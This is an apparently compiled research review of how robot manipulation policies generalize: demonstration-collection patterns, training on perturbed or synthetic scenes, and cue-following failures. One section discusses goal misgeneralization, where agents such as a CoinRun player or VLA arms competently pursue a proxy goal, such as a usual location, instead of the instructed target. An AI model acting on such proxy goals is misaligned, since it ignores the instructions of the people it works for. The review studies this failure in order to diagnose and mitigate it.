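```

In the L pattern, the collector starts from a base scene and changes one factor at a time, keeping the other at its base value. In the Stair pattern, the collector changes the fork, then the height, then the fork again, without going back to earlier values. In the Diagonal pattern, the collector changes both every time. With $N$ factors and $k$ values each, the patterns need the following numbers of scenes.

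| Pattern | Formula | Two factors, four values | Five factors, four values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | $k^N$ | 16 | 1,024 |
| L or Stair | $1 + N(k-1)$ | 7 | 16 |
| Diagonal | $k$ | 4 | 4 |

Gao and colleagues measure effort by the number of times the collector has to change a factor, because setting up takes the most work. Diagonal has fewer scenes, but each new one requires changing every factor, so it needs about as much work as L or Stair. They acknowledge that this measure is rough, since changing the table surface may mean travelling to another building, while changing a fork takes a second.

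The first tests of the patterns used Factor World, with ten values for each factor. Across ten pairs of factors, the L, Stair and Diagonal patterns performed nearly as well after 20 changes as the Complete pattern, which needs 100. All three generally did better than choosing combinations at random.

When all five factors varied at once, success was lower overall and only Stair clearly beat random choice. Gao and colleagues think this is because Stair covers more combinations, and more varied ones, than the other patterns. They also varied the number of demonstrations, up to 1,000, while keeping the number of factor changes at 50. Without variation, adding demonstrations hardly helped. Stair was the only pattern that gained significantly when the number of demonstrations rose from 500 to 1,000.

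### The same patterns on a real robot

Gao and colleagues then had a robot arm put a fork into a container in an office kitchen. They varied the type of fork, its position, the type of container, the table height and the table texture, with four values each. They recorded 160 demonstrations each for L and Stair, ten in each of 16 scenes. A control dataset had 160 demonstrations of the base scene alone.

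They trained some policies on these demonstrations only and used BridgeData V2 as well for others. BridgeData V2 is a public collection of robot demonstrations that was also used in the ★-Gen tests. They then tested each policy in 90 scenes that combined two non-base values, such as a new fork at a new table height. The L demonstrations included each of these values but none of the pairs.

The policy trained on L and BridgeData V2 succeeded in 59 of the 90 scenes. Training on the L demonstrations alone gave 28 successes, and training on BridgeData V2 with the unvaried demonstrations gave 22. On the real robot, then, neither the varied demonstrations nor the older data were enough alone. Gao and colleagues suggest that older data mattered more here than in simulation because a real kitchen always varies in small, uncontrolled ways. They also tried two frozen image encoders, R3M and VC-1, in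 place of BridgeData V2. On a subset of 27 scenes, the R3M policy succeeded twice and the VC-1 policy never did, while the BridgeData V2 policy succeeded 15 times.

When fork type was paired with any of the other four factors, the policy succeeded in 8 of 9 scenes, probably because all four forks allow a similar grasp. When fork position was paired with table height, it succeeded in only 2 of 9. Both factors change where the hand has to go, so a new combination of the two requires a grasp that no demonstration contains. Changes that alter only the image generally combined better than changes that alter the motion, which suggests that data collectors should record more combinations of positions and heights than of colours.

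In the hardest test, the researchers moved the robot to two other kitchens, with new countertops, lighting and clutter. In some attempts they also changed the fork, the container or the table height. The table shows successes out of 40 attempts. The first column is for policies trained with BridgeData V2 in the mix to the end, and the second is for policies that used it only for pretraining.

| Demonstrations from the first kitchen | BridgeData V2 throughout | BridgeData V2 for pretraining only | No BridgeData V2 |
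|---|---|---|---|
| Stair | 31 | 21 | 0 |
| L | 24 | 15 | 11 |
| No variation | 1 | 0 | – |

The jump from 1 success to 24 or 31 is much too large to be chance, and those policies all used the same number of demonstrations. The difference between Stair and L is less certain, because two equally good policies could easily score 31 and 24. The last column also shows how much individual training runs can vary. Without BridgeData V2, the Stair policy failed every time, while the L policy succeeded 11 times, all in the kitchen with the tiled counter.

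### Training on altered scenes

A more direct remedy is to include the expected changes in the demonstrations, but this may not fully restore performance. *THE COLOSSEUM* trained PerAct on 100 demonstrations per task with all the perturbations switched on and tested it in the same conditions. PerAct's success rate rose from 6.4% to about 27.5%, still 7 points below the 34.5% it reached when trained and tested in plain scenes.

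They infer that the perturbations make the tasks themselves harder, which is plausible for changes to size or friction. Alternatively, 100 demonstrations may be too few when every one looks different. Training on several times as many altered demonstrations would help separate these explanations.

Software can also add variety after recording. In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a video generator to redraw 200 real episodes with different surroundings and lighting. The generator follows the outlines in the original video, so the recorded motion still fits the new video. They trained π0 and Diffusion Policy with and without the synthetic videos, and tested each on a two-armed robot with 20 trials per condition.

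| Success rate (%) | Unchanged | Lighting | Distractors | Background | Table texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, pick up a toy, real data | 40 | 35 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| π0, pick up a toy, with synthetic data | 70 | 70 | 65 | 85 | 85 |
| π0, fold clothes, real data | 60 | 50 | 45 | 10 | 10 |
| π0, fold clothes, with synthetic data | 80 | 80 | 75 | 85 | 85 |
| Diffusion Policy, pick up a toy, real data | 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
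| Diffusion Policy, pick up a toy, with synthetic data | 70 | 75 | 70 | 85 | 85 |

The gains for new backgrounds and table textures are very large. Oddly, all three policies trained with synthetic data did better with these changes than in the unchanged scene. Each difference is one to three trials, which chance could explain, but every difference was in the same direction.

Tong and colleagues argue that the proportion of synthetic data has to be chosen carefully. They base this on comparing π0's predicted motions with recorded ones, without running the robot. With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the prediction error in changed scenes fell from 0.0700 to 0.0010. It stayed there with twice as much synthetic data as real, jumped to 0.0242 with three times as much, and dropped back to 0.0015 with four times as much. This isolated spike may only mean that one training run went badly.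 The error in unchanged scenes rose more steadily, from 0.0021 with no synthetic data to 0.0048 with five times as much as real, so too much synthetic data does seem to reduce accuracy there. The robot tests compared real data with only one mixture, so they do not show that the choice of proportion mattered.

### Changes left out of the training

Training data can't include every possible change, so it matters whether training on some changes helps with others. Fei and colleagues' retraining of OpenVLA-OFT is a partial test, because the altered scenes included every kind of change in LIBERO-Plus except displaced targets and new starting poses.

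The version trained on altered scenes had a 79.5% success rate across all LIBERO-Plus variants, compared with 67.9% for the version trained on all four suites without them. Most of the gain came from camera changes, which the training data included. Success rose from 78.6% to 89.3% under sensor noise and from 68.7% to 77.6% under changed layouts, though the layout score combines added objects, which were in the training data, with displaced targets, which were not.

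The clearest case is the starting pose, where success rose from 21.7% to 30.3%. That rise is weak evidence of carry-over, because the standard OpenVLA-OFT, with a separate model for each suite and no altered scenes in training, scored 31.9%, and the difference between the two ordinary versions of the policy is larger than the rise.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* later tested the same retrained model on its own set of changes, and the model's advantage disappeared. The model averaged 59.2% over 22 changes made before the attempt, compared with 59.3% for the version trained without altered scenes. Over 20 changes made during the attempt, the averages were 63.8% and 64.3%.

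Even the retrained model's camera training didn't help when the cameras were shifted before the attempt. It succeeded about 10% of the time, compared with about 14% for the ordinary model, although it had scored 92.8% on the camera changes in LIBERO-Plus. The two benchmarks move cameras differently. Fei and colleagues moved only the third-person camera, while *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also allows errors in how the cameras are positioned relative to each other. Cui and colleagues had also found that this model gained nothing when the wrist camera moved. Training on one kind of camera change can therefore fail to prepare a model for another.

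There are a few hints that training with variety in one factor helps with another. Random cropping helped Xie and colleagues' policies with new table textures, although cropping doesn't change textures. Tong and colleagues describe synthetic edits to surroundings and lighting, not added objects, yet their policies also did better with distractors. π0's success rate rose by 30 to 35 points with distractors, but it also rose by 20 to 30 points in unchanged scenes, so most of the gain was general improvement. Only Diffusion Policy clearly became more robust to distractors, with its success rate rising from 0% to 70% when they were present.

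*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations with five kinds of change, using ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks, and then tested it with the same kinds of change on other tasks. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from tests with obstacles in the robot's path, which π0.5 learned to go around, raising its success from 19.8% to 96.3%. The other four kinds of change improved by only 2 to 13 points, and with shifted cameras the policy still succeeded only 20.8% of the time.

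## Failures in which the policy follows a cue instead of the task

A success rate does not show how the arm failed. It may have closed its fingers beside the object, or it may have picked up the wrong object and carried it to the basket. These failures need different fixes. A missed grasp calls for better vision or finer control, but carrying the wrong object to the basket suggests that the policy learned a different rule from the one its trainers intended.

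### Competent behaviour with the wrong aim

Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralization*. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues take the term from Langosco and colleagues (2022) and Shah and colleagues (2022) in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). A policy misgeneralizes its goal when it keeps its abilities in a new situation but behaves as if it were pursuing a *proxy goal*, which led to much the same behaviour as the intended goal during training but leads to different behaviour in the new situation.

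The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lies at the far right of the level during training. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, 2024) put the coin in random places, and their agent jumped over it and kept heading right.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the idea precise by comparing the best policies for each goal. Let $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the average score of policy $\pi$ in situation $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$, and $V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)$ its score under the proxy $\tilde R$. Training in situation $\theta$ gives no reason to reject the proxy if

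$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\ \subseteq\ \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A scene can distinguish the intended goal from a proxy if some policy that is best at the proxy does clearly worse on the intended goal. In a LIBERO scene with the salad dressing in its usual place, every policy that is best at "grasp whatever stands there" is also best at "grasp the salad dressing", so the scene can't distinguish the two goals. Swapping the salad dressing and the soup makes them distinguishable, because a policy that grasps whatever stands in the usual place will then grasp the soup.

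They also prove that a few distinguishing situations in the training set may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, a share $\alpha$ of the training situations distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy, and training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average score. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most $\alpha$, so training can end with that policy if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, and it concerns training by reward, which behaviour cloning does not use. Something similar should happen in imitation, though, because a handful of demonstrations with the bottle elsewhere adds little to the total loss of a policy that always reaches for the usual place.

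*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an older term from imitation learning, *causal confusion*, which comes from work by de Haan and colleagues. Recordings show what the demonstrator saw and did, but not which parts of the scene were the reason for each action, so the learner may base its actions on irrelevant features. A causally confused policy may become clumsy when those features change, whereas goal misgeneralization requires that the behaviour stay skilled.

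Chen and colleagues trained ACT in simulation to pick up a red cube with one robot arm and pass it to the other, on a table with six other cubes. Success dropped sharply when they removed the other cubes. Their remedy, Causal-ACT, trains a single network with many random subsets of the image features, and they then test the subsets and keep the one that works best. Causal-ACT did much better than plain ACT on the emptier table, and about as well as ACT trained on randomised scenes, without needing extra demonstrations.

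### Four premises

To conclude that a robot failed because it followed a cue, one needs four premises.

1. The cue and the intended target went together in the demonstrations.
2. The test separates them, and the task is still possible.
3. The robot still acts competently.
4. When the experimenter varies the cue, the robot's behaviour varies with it.

The six cubes show how the claim about the demonstrations can be wrong. If the cubes stood in the same places every time, they gave no information about where the red one was. The policy may have used them as landmarks, but the emptier table was also unlike any training image, and that alone could explain the drop. The best control is to create the pairing deliberately, so that researchers know which cues were paired with which tasks. Training a second policy on the same tasks without the pairing shows how much of the failure the pairing causes.

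A test that separates cue and target can also make the task impossible or unclear. Some displaced objects in LIBERO-PRO lay beyond the arm's reach, and the word "orange" could mean a carton of orange juice as well as the fruit. To rule this out, someone has to complete the same task from the same starting state, for example with a scripted planner or a different policy.

Even when a task is possible in principle, the policy may lack the skill to do it. One way to check is to bring the hand close to the object first. Similar help raised π0's success with displaced objects. *Ground, Guide, Act* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO. A controller that knew the true object positions moved the open gripper above the correct object, then the unchanged policy took over. In 390 attempts with changed positions, π0.5 lifted the correct object 42.3% of the time on its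 own and 93.1% of the time with this help. When the instruction named a new target, the rate rose from 40.0% to 91.5%.

π0.5 could evidently grasp these objects. But the controller supplied both the choice of object and the journey to it, so a policy that had chosen correctly and could not get there would have gained just as much. Other parts of the task were also weak. With changed positions, the robot finished fewer than half the tasks until the controller did the carrying too, which raised success to 68.5%.

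A single odd run is weak evidence that a policy follows a particular cue. A robot that picks up the wrong object may have gone for the nearest or tallest one, or made a mistake. To test for a cue, the experimenter has to vary the suspected cue while keeping everything else the same, record what the robot does each time, and compare the results with chance. This control takes the most work, and many studies omit it.

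### The missing salad dressing

Zhou and colleagues show LIBERO-PRO runs in which the arm grasped at the empty spot or took the soup that had replaced the salad dressing. These runs meet some of the conditions above. Position and target were almost perfectly correlated in training, because LIBERO hardly moves its targets, and the arm completed a recognisable grasp.

However, the task was impossible in both tests because there was no salad dressing on the table. No demonstration shows a robot declining to act, so it is unclear what a well-trained imitator should have done. The runs show where the arm goes when it has no correct option, but they don't show that it ignores a target it could have reached. They are also single examples, and because each task has only one usual target location, they can't show whether the arm would reach somewhere else if that location changed.

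A better test leaves every object on the table and changes which one the instruction names. In the ManipScope study, Li and colleagues ran this test on LIBERO-Object with versions of π0.5 and StarVLA, another VLA, trained on LIBERO. The suite's targets stand in only two places, but each scene also has places where no target ever stood. The researchers recorded which object the arm first moved by at least 5 cm.

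| Where the named object stands | π0.5 moved it first | StarVLA moved it first |
|---|---|---|
| The usual target place for that scene | 99 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| The other place where targets stand in training | 99 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| A place where no target ever stood | 49 of 400 | 0 of 400 |

The policies had apparently learned object names such as "soup" as locations, so the second row may not show that they understand the names. In the 400 runs in the last row, the instruction named an object, such as the alphabet soup, that stood in one of the unused places. In the task where that object was the target, it had stood in one of the two target places. π0.5 went to that target place and took whatever was there in 295 of the 400 runs, and StarVLA did so in 391.

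A policy that ignored the name and always took the scene's usual target would also match this pattern whenever the two tasks shared a place. If the ten tasks are split about evenly between the two places, it would match about half the time, well below both counts. However, Li and colleagues counted these runs only after seeing the data, and the demonstrations contain no grasps at the unused places. The arm could therefore have avoided the soup because it had not learned to grasp there, but that would not explain why it chose the soup's old place over the other familiar one.

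### Which block the arm moves first

RoboTwin's blocks start in such varied positions that a policy cannot learn to identify a block's colour or size by its position. But the scripted demonstrator always handles the red block first in the tasks with red, green and blue blocks, and the smallest block first in the task of ordering blocks by size. Each task also has only one goal, so the instruction never determines which block to pick up.

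Li and colleagues tested policies trained on these demonstrations in ten new scenes that require picking one object out of several. They froze a starting state and replayed it once for each candidate object, changing only which one the instruction named. A policy passes on that state if it moves the named object first in every replay. With $k$ candidates, a policy that picked at random would pass with probability

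$$\left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^{k} = k^{-k}$$

which is 25% for two candidates and 3.7% for three. Averaged over the ten scenes, it is 16%.

Ten policies passed on 39 of 1,000 states, or 3.9%. On 68% of the states, the arm moved the same object first whatever the instruction named, compared with 33% for random picking. The pass rate is below chance because the choices were systematic. For example, an arm that always takes the red block gets only one instruction right per state, so it never passes.

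Li and colleagues ran an unusually complete set of controls. To check that the tasks were possible, they gave them to an agent built on GPT-6, a general-purpose model, which passed on 44 of 50 states. To check whether the policies lacked the necessary skills, they tested them on the training tasks related to the new scenes. Nine of the ten policies completed at least nine of the ten tasks in 70% or more of attempts. Excluding the policy-scene pairs in which the policy's skills were weak lowered the pass rate further, to 3.1%.

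They also checked whether the arm had merely bumped into the wrong object. In 2,400 repeated runs with gripper records, the robot grasped an object other than the target in 83% of the failures and 5.8% of the successes.

The new scenes might have confused the policies, so the researchers repeated the test on the original training tasks. When asked to pick up the blue block, five of six policies never moved it first in 100 runs, and in 99 of those runs they moved the red one. For the size task, the researchers wrote down in advance that policies would move the smallest block first under every instruction. When asked for the largest block, eight policies moved it first in 1 of 160 runs and moved the smallest first in 145. In 112 of these runs, the robot went on to complete the original ordering task despite the changed instruction.

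Robots often ignore instructions in familiar scenes. Zheng and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT lifted the training target in 94.0% of attempts when the instruction named another object. The block experiments also identify a regularity in the demonstrations that predicts which object the arm takes instead of the named one.

The link to the demonstrations is not proven. The smallest block may also be the easiest to grasp, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The demonstrations also don't force a fixed choice, since LingBot-VA and π0.5 trained on the same ones as the other policies but passed on 10 and 6 of the 10 states, respectively, in the scene with three colours. Retraining a policy on demonstrations that handle the blue block first would test the link directly.

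The fixed choices also distort ordinary success rates. When the target was the smaller of two blocks, the twelve policies in the full benchmark succeeded in 77.0% of attempts. When the target was a block on a plate, with another block beside the plate, they succeeded in 1.2%. Whatever the instruction, the policies usually took the smaller block in the first scene and the block beside the plate in the second. A high score in the first scene is therefore poor evidence that a policy understands size, because the target happened to be the block the policies usually took anyway.

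### A background colour and a pulling motion

Cues can also come from the surroundings. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) set up such a case with a real robot that had to take a book from a shelf. The robot had to pull vertically if another book was stacked on the target, and could otherwise pull horizontally. The demonstrations contained both motions equally often, but each appeared more often with a particular background colour, and white went mostly with the horizontal pull.

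The researchers trained a diffusion policy and tested it 25 times against the white background, varying the number and position of the other books. It succeeded in 11 of the 25 attempts (44%). When it failed, it typically pulled horizontally and made the stacked book fall.

They then looked for the demonstrations responsible. Their method estimates how strongly each demonstration pushed the policy towards each action the robot took in the recorded attempts. It counts this influence as positive if the attempt succeeded and negative if it failed, then ranks the demonstrations by their totals. Many of the lowest-ranked demonstrations showed horizontal pulls against a white background. After they removed the worst demonstrations and retrained the policy, it succeeded in 21 of 25 attempts (84%). If the two policies were equally good, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

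The experiment satisfies most of the premises. The researchers created the pairing themselves, the retrained policy showed that the task was possible, and the wrong pull was a motion the robot had learned properly. But the background was white in every test, so the researchers could not see whether the motion changed with the background colour. Removing horizontal pulls might have made the policy pull vertically more often against any background, which would also raise success if most of the test shelves had a stacked book. Repeating the tests with the other background would distinguish between the two explanations.

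The same experiment shows that failures can be misleading without such a check. The failed attempts contained both the stacked book and the white background. Demo-SCORE, a competing method that trains a classifier to tell successful attempts from failed ones, appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book, according to Agia and colleagues.

### Camera views paired with tasks

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied the cue, camera angle, using a simulated test designed by Xing, Luo and colleagues. The test has ten LIBERO tasks in two groups of five. In training, the policy saw one group only from cameras at 10° to 25° and the other only from cameras at 55° to 70°. At test time, they swapped the views, so the robot had to do each task from an angle at which it had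 seen only the other group.

The test cameras stood at 10° and 70°, the outer edges of the training ranges, so every task and every view was familiar but their combination was new. The basic VLA never completed the requested task. In 73% of attempts, it instead carried out a task from the group paired with that view in training.

This is very clear evidence of cue-following, because the policy carried out a complete but wrong task well, and the view predicted which group that task came from. The other 27% of attempts failed in some other way, which the measure does not describe. Pooled robot datasets can create the same pairing of view and task by accident, because each source tends to contribute its own tasks with its own look.

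The remedy that Kim and colleagues propose is called DILL (Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead). It first trains two video encoders. The *task encoder* learns to give the same clip nearly the same representation when software changes its viewpoint, background, lighting or image quality. The *domain encoder* learns the opposite, to give different clips similar representations if they share the same alteration. Both use a contrastive loss,

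$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_i^{+})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{B}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k^{+})/\tau\big)}$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i^{+}$ are the representations of two matching clips, $B$ is the number of pairs in the batch, $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely two representations point in the same direction, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates near matches from distant ones. The loss is low when each clip is closer to its partner than to the other clips. A further penalty discourages the two encoders from storing the same information.

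The researchers then train the policy both to imitate the demonstrations and to predict the task encoder's representation of the next few frames. Another penalty keeps the domain encoder's information out of the policy's representation of the current scene. The encoders are not needed when the robot runs.

The table gives success rates for several versions of the policy. The midpoint column comes from tests without swapping, at unfamiliar angles between the two training ranges.

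| Version | Training pairings | Midpoint views | Swapped views | Did a task that went with the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic VLA | 68% | 22% | 0% | 73% |
| Basic VLA, also trained on the altered clips | 82% | 10% | 2% | 69% |
| Predicts ordinary video features | 76% | 24% | 0% | 65% |
| DILL without prediction | 50% | 62% | 62% | 3% |
| DILL | 66% | 62% | 58% | 5% |

Training on the altered clips barely reduced reliance on the view. The clips came from other datasets, so the LIBERO demonstrations still paired each view with one group of tasks.

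DILL also didn't need the future prediction it is named for to remove the shortcut, since the version without it did at least as well with swapped views. The result was the same on a real robot, where the researchers paired target colours with viewpoints and then swapped the pairings. The basic VLA followed the instruction in 29.7% of attempts and took the shortcut in 47.2%. DILL followed the instruction in 80.2% of attempts and a version that predicted the current scene instead of the future did so in 83.3%, and neither ever took the shortcut.

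Kim and colleagues warn against removing too much, because a feature that is only a cue in one set of demonstrations can be part of the task in another. For example, a policy that always discards the background would lose something it needs when a background pattern is part of the arrangement.

### Failures that do not qualify

If every demonstration used the same white lamp, a robot that misses a green cube under a red lamp has probably not followed a cue, because the light never helped to predict an action. The arm still moves toward the cube, but the red light makes the cube look unfamiliar, and the fingers close in the wrong place.

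Lighting would count as a cue if it had matched the task in training and the robot then followed it instead of the instruction at test time. Suppose people recorded all the cup tasks in the morning and all the bowl tasks in the evening. If the robot then successfully picked up the bowl when told to pick up the cup in the evening, and the cup when told to pick up the bowl in the morning, all four premises would hold.

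Kim and colleagues tested DILL on LIBERO-Plus with only the outside camera. Under altered light, DILL's success rate fell 12 points, while that of the basic VLA trained on the altered clips fell 25. They present these results as evidence that mitigating shortcuts also improves robustness. That may be so, but these success rates, like most benchmark scores for lighting and other visual changes, don't show whether the robots that failed were following cues. OpenVLA-OFT also succeeded more often than DILL under altered light, 76.8% against 69.4%, without any training to mitigate shortcuts.

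ManipScope is a benchmark designed to detect wrong choices, but some of the failures in it were of other kinds. The robot failed in 9,587 of 13,200 attempts at eleven scenes. It moved only the correct object in 3.0% of these failures and moved nothing in 12.4%. For one task, picking up a block behind a can, it moved nothing in 60.1% of the failures. In 50 of a smaller set of 315 runs with closer measurements, the robot selected the correct object first and then failed to finish. Counting all of these failures as cue-following would exaggerate how common it is.

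Zhou and colleagues report that a policy could put a bowl on a stove and could turn on the stove, but always failed when one instruction asked for both. They describe its motions as fragments of trained trajectories. If the robot reliably did one of the trained tasks and stopped, that would be evidence that the policy was following a cue, but a policy that had never practiced joining two tasks could also fail in many other ways.

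### A place to reach or a motion to repeat

Researchers can agree that an arm closed its gripper on the empty spot where a bottle used to stand and still disagree about why. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a replayed motion. Calling it goal misgeneralization implies that the arm is trying to reach that spot and would correct its course to get there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note a similar difference in emphasis between goal misgeneralization, which is about an unintended reward, and shortcut learning, which is about an unintended rule for acting.

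Some evidence suggests that policies replay learned motions. In LIBERO-PRO, the arm's path hardly changed when the instruction was replaced with random letters. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, found something similar when the policy had the right target and only the motion needed to change. Xu made containers heavier without changing their shape, for example raising a white mug from 16.5 to 186.1 grams, and signalled the change by mentioning or showing the contents. Most of the six VLAs lifted the heavier objects with much the same motion, and success fell. Three policies moved differently, but they were responding to the new words or pixels, and none lifted heavier objects more slowly, as people do.

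Other results don't fit the explanation that the policy repeats a fixed motion. The RoboTwin policies moved the red block first even though it could start anywhere in a wide region and at any angle, so they had to locate it each time. CoinRun's agent also has to get past different obstacles in each level as it moves right. Motus, one of the RoboTwin policies, predicts a short video of what will happen next. In the 77 runs where Li and colleagues could read the predicted target, the arm always touched that object later, and it was the wrong one in 46 of them, so the choice of object was already present in the prediction. This is weaker evidence than the varied block positions, because a predicted video can be as memorised as a motion.

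Flexible behaviour doesn't prove that the policy ever represented the intended goal. Trinh and colleagues tested this in CoinRun by training a second program to decide, at each step, whether to hand control to an expert. When this program received the game's images, it called the expert on 11.4% of steps with the coin present and never when it was absent. When it received only the agent's internal features, it called the expert on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without. They conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't seem to represent the coin. The agent therefore probably didn't weigh the coin against the right-hand wall and choose the wall. "Pursuing the wrong goal" then describes only its behaviour, which is enough to meet the "as if" definition.

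Removing the bottle and changing the robot arm's starting pose in the same test could help show whether a policy is replaying movements or steering towards the bottle's old spot. From the new pose, a policy that replays small relative movements would miss the spot, while one that steers towards it would still get there. The test would not work for X-VLA, which outputs absolute positions, because replaying those would also bring the hand to the old spot.

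π0.5 probably falls between the two, since it corrects its reach towards a displaced bottle but only over a short range. Neither "replay" nor "pursuit of a place" describes that well. The distinction still affects what to expect from a robot in a new room. If someone nudges the arm on its way to the wrong place, a replayed motion will probably miss, but a policy that steers towards the place will correct itself and carry on.
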